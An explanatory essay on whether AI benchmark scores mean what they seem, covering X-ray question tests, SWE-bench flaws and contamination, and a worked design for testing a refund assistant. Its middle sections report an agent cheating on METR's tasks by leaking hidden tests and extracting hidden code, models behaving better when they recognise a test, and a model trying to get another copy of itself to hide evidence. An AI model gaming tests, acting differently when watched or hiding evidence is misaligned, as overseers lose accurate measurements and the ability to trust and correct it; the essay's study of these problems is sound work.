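The first three models used the X-rays, but not very well. They kept about half of their correct answers when those answers had become wrong. LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral changed its answers about equally often in both conditions, so its answers didn't depend on the finding.

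Removing the X-rays would have been a less accurate test than swapping them. The swaps show that Qwen did not mostly ignore the X-rays, even though it kept 64% of its correct answers without any image. Gemma sensibly declined to answer any question about a finding when there was no image, so removing the image doesn't show how Gemma uses an X-ray when it has one.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a language model that received only the questions. It scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that had the X-rays. On one set of questions, where the right answer was always yes, it scored 91.8%. But when they counted only questions that depend on the X-ray and weighted the yes and no cases equally, Gemma led the text-only model by 10.4 points. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, compared with 50% to 73% for the AI systems.

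### An agent that cheated on its test

Agents are programs that carry out long tasks by using tools, for instance to edit files and run code. This lets them sometimes pass a test by interfering with it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

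GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how these attempts are counted.

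| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. That may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, or too high, if METR missed some of the cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

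Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for measuring a long horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck.

For these reasons, METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating isn't a fixed property of the model.

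### Correct programs that fail and memorized ones that pass

A coding benchmark can mislead even if the model follows the rules. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of each problem and has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of why scores had risen so little.

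The auditors examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct program that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

If a model could solve none of these 82 problems without inside information, the highest score it could honestly reach would be about 84%. (The auditors deliberately chose problems that o3 had trouble with, so the other 362 probably contain a smaller share of flaws.)

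OpenAI also found that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had seen some of the benchmark material in training. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about the benchmark, each could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some problems. The test did not measure how many points they gained from having seen the material.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix may know a detail that a flawed test requires but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the possibility that this parameter was added in a particular version of the software. A good programmer would fail a problem like this unless they remembered the original fix.

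OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken too. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. This was possible partly because some of the tests accepted incomplete solutions.

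### Models that recognise a test

Researchers also test how models behave, for instance whether they follow rules or deceive their users. These tests can give the wrong result if a model recognises that it is being tested. If training rewards good conduct mostly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

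Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of real jobs but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. It will look like a clear improvement, although the model's conduct in real jobs hasn't changed. (These figures are invented.)

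Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. The researchers had also trained models not to act covertly, and could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognised the tests.

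In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. They built a tool to measure this ability and find which tests are easiest to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models by training linear probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the models use the information. The probes may also have picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

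A model that recognises tests may still behave just as well in real use, but this is hard for testers to show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises tests, since it can recognise one without writing about it.

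METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI had told METR about incidents of misbehaviour during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might only have learned to avoid getting caught.

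## How to design such a test

Benchmark designers often leave out the checks that would help explain a high score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed LLM benchmarks to find out how often they do this. They started with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 for the review.

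| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first two figures make the benchmarks look better than they are. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks defined their subject in a way that most researchers would accept. The evidence that a benchmark measures the right ability could be as little as its designers suggesting that their questions captured what users want.

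These percentages are rough. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, it would take a lot of disagreement to turn 16% into a majority.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, report the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean quotes an academic reviewer who called this advice "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

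The second recommendation matters most for finding out why a model succeeds. If a task needs a skill besides the one being measured, Bean and colleagues advise testing that skill separately. They apply this to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems whose designers attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want to know how much each skill contributes before anyone treats a score as evidence of logical reasoning.

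### A refund rule and a rival explanation

Suppose a shop refunds an item if it arrived damaged and the customer reports the damage within 23 days of delivery. It gives no other refunds. The shop fine-tunes an assistant on the written rule and several thousand answered customer questions. The assistant then answers 96% of 500 held-out questions correctly.

The tester first states a claim that could turn out to be false. "The assistant understands refunds" is too vague. A better claim is that the assistant has learned both refund conditions, damage and the time limit, and can use them in tasks unlike the customer questions.

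The tester also needs a rival explanation, and the obvious one is keyword matching. People whose new lamp arrives broken usually complain within days, so nearly every message containing a word such as "damaged", "broken" or "cracked" qualifies for a refund, and other messages rarely do. An assistant could therefore do very well by looking for these words and ignoring the dates.

Building this rival and running it on the held-out questions takes only a few lines of code. If the program scores 95%, the assistant's 96% is hardly any evidence that it learned the rule. If it scores only 70%, keyword matching can't explain the assistant's score by itself, and the tester should look for a better rival. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) did something similar with real benchmarks in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*. They trained simple classifiers on short sequences of words from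 multiple-choice questions, and the classifiers scored high on several benchmarks without having the abilities those benchmarks were meant to measure. This shows that an LLM could use the same word patterns, though it doesn't prove that LLMs do.

The assistant's 20 wrong answers are also worth reading. If most of them involve customers who reported damage too late and were offered a refund anyway, they are the mistakes we would expect from keyword matching. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends this kind of error analysis and gives an example in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. Twenty errors are too few to establish whether the assistant is matching keywords, but they take little time to read.

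### Tasks on which the two explanations disagree

The tester now writes transfer tasks for which the claim and the rival predict different answers.

| Task | If the assistant knows the rule | If it matches keywords |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror arrived cracked on 12 March. What is the last day to report it? | 4 April | No particular date, or a guess based on other shops |
| A lamp arrived broken on 20 January. The customer reported it on 18 February, and a colleague gave a refund. Was that a mistake? | Yes, the report came six days late | No, because the lamp was broken |
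| Invent a case in which a damaged item just fails to qualify. | The customer reports the damage on day 24 | Any case that mentions damage |

The 23-day limit is useful because it is unusual. An LLM has read many shops' return policies, and 30 days is a common limit. If this shop also allowed 30 days, the assistant could give the right date without having learned anything from the shop. The second task also guards against this guess. Since 18 February is 29 days after delivery, an assistant that assumed a 30-day limit would wrongly approve the refund, as would one that matched keywords.

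Each type of task needs many versions. The colleague's decision should be correct in about half of them, or an assistant that always reported a mistake could get a perfect score. For the invented cases, a person or a program can count the days between the two dates. The tester shouldn't require a complicated answer format, since following it would be an auxiliary demand. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output. They suggest testing that skill separately and letting the model try again after a formatting error.

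Before running anything, the tester should write down the predictions and the score that will count as a pass. Otherwise, a tester who sees a score of, say, 70% may be tempted to decide that it was good enough.

### The controls

An assistant might know the rule and still miscount the days, so the tester also asks which date falls 23 days after 12 March, without mentioning refunds. If the assistant often gets this wrong, its failures on the refund dates are only weak evidence that it doesn't know the rule.

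In another set of questions, the keywords suggest the wrong answer. One customer writes, "The box was damaged but the lamp is fine, I just don't like the colour", and should not get a refund. Another writes, "The lamp came yesterday in three pieces", and should get one, although the message contains none of the usual keywords. All these customers write within the time limit, so the questions test only whether the assistant recognises damage. The keyword program should get nearly all of them wrong. They are more informative than questions on which it would score 50%, because a score near zero is hard to explain by confusion or guessing.

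People who have read the rule should do the same tasks with the same instructions. Their answers may reveal a fault in the tasks. For instance, some people might count the day of delivery as day 1 and answer 3 April instead of 4 April. The tester would then have to clarify the rule or accept both answers. The human scores also show how well someone who certainly knows the rule can be expected to do.

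The tester also gives the tasks to the original model, before any fine-tuning. This model should fail without the shop's rule and pass with the rule in its prompt. If it passes without the rule, the tasks must contain clues or be solvable with general knowledge, and the assistant's success is no evidence that it learned the rule. If it fails even with the rule, the tasks may be too hard for a model of this kind.

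It would also be good to check that the tasks can catch a keyword matcher. The tester can fine-tune another copy of the model on the same customer questions, leaving out the written rule and every date. This copy cannot learn the time limit, so if it still passes the tasks about dates, those tasks are flawed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that used known positive cases in a similar way, along with a null test that compared two sets of answers from the same model. A sound procedure should find a difference in the known positive cases and none in the null test.

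The null test matters because an LLM usually picks its words partly at random. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026). Running each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a comparison of two models on 198 questions can reliably detect a gap as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

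Asking each question several times can't make up for having too few questions, because the score also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Miller advises against turning off the randomness in the model's answers unless people will use the model at that setting, since doing so can change the average score and even increase the variation between questions.

### Looking for the tasks in the training data

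The shop can search its own fine-tuning data for questions about last refund dates or colleagues' mistakes. If it finds many, those tasks no longer test transfer. Searching for exact wording isn't enough because, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, it can miss paraphrases, translations and other variants.

Searching the original model's training data is harder because the developers of most of the best-known models keep that data secret. A few developers publish theirs. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the trillions of tokens in an open OLMo model's full training data and finds exact matches for the model's output within seconds.

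Outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a set of questions. One method compares how well the model predicts the text of those questions with how well it predicts the text of similar ones that it certainly wasn't trained on. Some methods, including the one in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), need only the access that any paying customer has.

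These methods are not reliable enough to certify that a test is clean. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of them on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. The most successful method needed a comparison set of unseen questions that closely resembled the suspect ones. Without one, a difference in style could look like a sign of training. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such methods can't replace an open record of the training data.

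A check that finds nothing may also just have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, recommend measuring a method's strength beforehand on questions known to be seen and unseen. If e is the average difference between the two kinds in the method's score, measured in standard deviations, the smallest share of seen questions that the method can reliably detect among m questions is roughly

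smallest detectable share = 2.486 ÷ (e × √m).

With e = 0.5 and 200 questions, this is about 35%. If the model had trained on 20% of the questions, the check would probably miss it. This figure is only a guide, because Shihab and colleagues found that plans based on this kind of formula were unreliable when the planned number of questions was small. They suggest simulating the actual check instead.

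A better option is for the shop to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on the real rule and the other on a version with a limit of 17 days. Both copies had the same original training data, so if one gives 4 April as the last day for the mirror and the other gives 29 March, the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

A shop that buys a finished assistant should write new tasks, keep them private, and ask the seller what data the assistant was trained on. Even if the seller truthfully says the tasks weren't in that data, some doubt would remain, because training on material with a similar structure can also raise scores, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out.

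### How large a drop is convincing

Suppose the tester picks 200 customer questions, with a higher share of unusual cases than customers normally send, and rewrites each so that the keywords suggest the wrong answer. The assistant gets 90% of the originals and 75% of the rewritten questions right. The tester wants to know how much of the 15-point drop could be due to which questions they happened to pick.

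If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the standard error of the drop would be

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 0.037. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 8 to 22 points. If the tester repeated the experiment many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true drop.

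But each altered question is paired with an original. Some refund cases are harder than others in both versions, and in the calculation above that variation adds to the uncertainty of both scores. The tester can remove much of this added uncertainty by comparing each altered question with its own original. Suppose the answers divide as follows.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
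|---|---|---|
| Original right | 146 | 34 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

The drop is still (34 − 4) ÷ 200, or 15 points, and only the 38 pairs with different results contribute to it. The standard error is now √((38/200 − 0.15²)/200), or about 2.9 points, which narrows the interval to between 9 and 21 points.

Pairing helps only if the assistant tends to get both versions right or both wrong. If its results on the two versions were unrelated, we would expect about 45 pairs in the top right cell and 15 in the bottom left, and the interval would again run from 8 to 22. Miller calls the improvement "free" because the tester already has the data and only has to analyse it by question.

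Detecting smaller effects requires many more questions. With the same share of mismatched pairs, the tester would need about 590 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of five points. In a similar calculation for comparing two models, Miller finds that detecting a gap of three points takes about 969 questions.

The number of questions can be misleading if many of them are near copies. If the tester had written ten versions each of only 20 refund cases, and the assistant always got all ten versions of a case right or all ten wrong, the 200 questions would provide only as much information as 20. The first interval would be about three times as wide, roughly from −8 to 38, and the drop could easily be luck. Miller found this problem in a real benchmark that asks several questions about each passage of text, where the correct standard error was three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument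 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this by treating all the paraphrases of a question as one unit.

The usual formula also fails on very small sets. If the assistant gets 20 out of 20 invented cases right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true score is certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which, even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true score 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the two sets of 200 questions, a method based on Wilson intervals gives nearly the same result as the simple formula.

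A real drop in score could also occur because the altered questions are harder. If people who know the rule score 97% on both versions, the altered questions aren't much harder for them, and the assistant probably relies on the keywords to some extent. The keyword answer is wrong for every altered question, and the assistant got 75% of them right, so it followed the keywords on at most a quarter.

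### Reading the results together

No single result is enough to choose between the claim and the rival. The table applies only if people pass all the tasks and the original model passes the transfer tasks when the rule is in its prompt. "Pass" means a score close to people's. For the swapped keywords, "fail" means a score close to the keyword program's.

| Transfer tasks | Date arithmetic alone | Swapped keywords | Original model without the rule | What the results support |
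|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The assistant learned the rule and uses it |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | It learned the rule but answers customers mostly by keyword |
| Pass | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass | The transfer tasks don't require the shop's rule |
| Pass | Fail | Pass or fail | Fail | The answers may have been in the training data, or the grading is too lenient |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Keyword matching |
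| Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | It recognises damage by meaning but doesn't know the time limit or can't apply it |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | It relies on keywords, and may or may not know the time limit |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | It recognises damage by meaning, and may or may not know the time limit |

The second row is easy to overlook. An assistant could work out last refund dates correctly and still answer the next customer by looking for the word "damaged". Someone who ran only the transfer tasks would trust the assistant too much. The shop cares most about what happens to customers, so for the shop this result is a failure.

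The sixth row requires one more experiment, in which the tester repeats the transfer tasks with the rule in the assistant's prompt. If the assistant passes, it can apply the time limit but either hadn't learned it or couldn't recall it. In either case, the shop can easily fix the problem by including the rule in every prompt.

Real scores often fit neither "pass" nor "fail" in the table, as when an assistant gets 75% of the altered questions right. The tester should then look for a pattern in the errors. For instance, the assistant might recognise damage by meaning in short messages but rely on keywords in long ones. The tester should test this hypothesis on new questions.

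### What a good test can't settle

Like altered questions, transfer tasks can become training material once they are published. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the benchmark from their training data. The string works only if developers cooperate. Even developers who never train on the questions may keep whichever methods raise the score, and so gradually fit their models to the test.

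Passing a test is also evidence only against rival explanations that predicted failure. All the tasks about the mirror and the lamp give the date of delivery and no earlier date. An assistant that counted 23 days from the first date in the message would pass them, then wrongly refuse a customer who mentioned the order date first. A tester who thought of this possibility could easily check for it with a message that gives the order date before the delivery date.

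Using several tests helps less if they share a flaw. Suppose an assistant without the knowledge being tested has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. If it can pass only because the same lenient program grades them all, its chance of passing all three may still be 20%.

Real benchmarks do seem to share flaws. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, how answers were scored predicted agreement between benchmarks better than which ability they were supposed to measure. The effect was largest for benchmarks that used an LLM as the judge.

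They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Adding BBQ to a set of reasoning tests would therefore provide less independent evidence than you'd expect from a test of bias.

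Agreement between rankings is indirect evidence, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, because generally stronger models tend to do better on everything. But it is still a good reason for the shop to vary how it scores its tasks. The shop could have a program check the dates, ask staff to judge the invented cases, and use multiple choice for the colleague's decisions. If an assistant did well on all three, a quirk in the scoring would be unlikely to explain its success.
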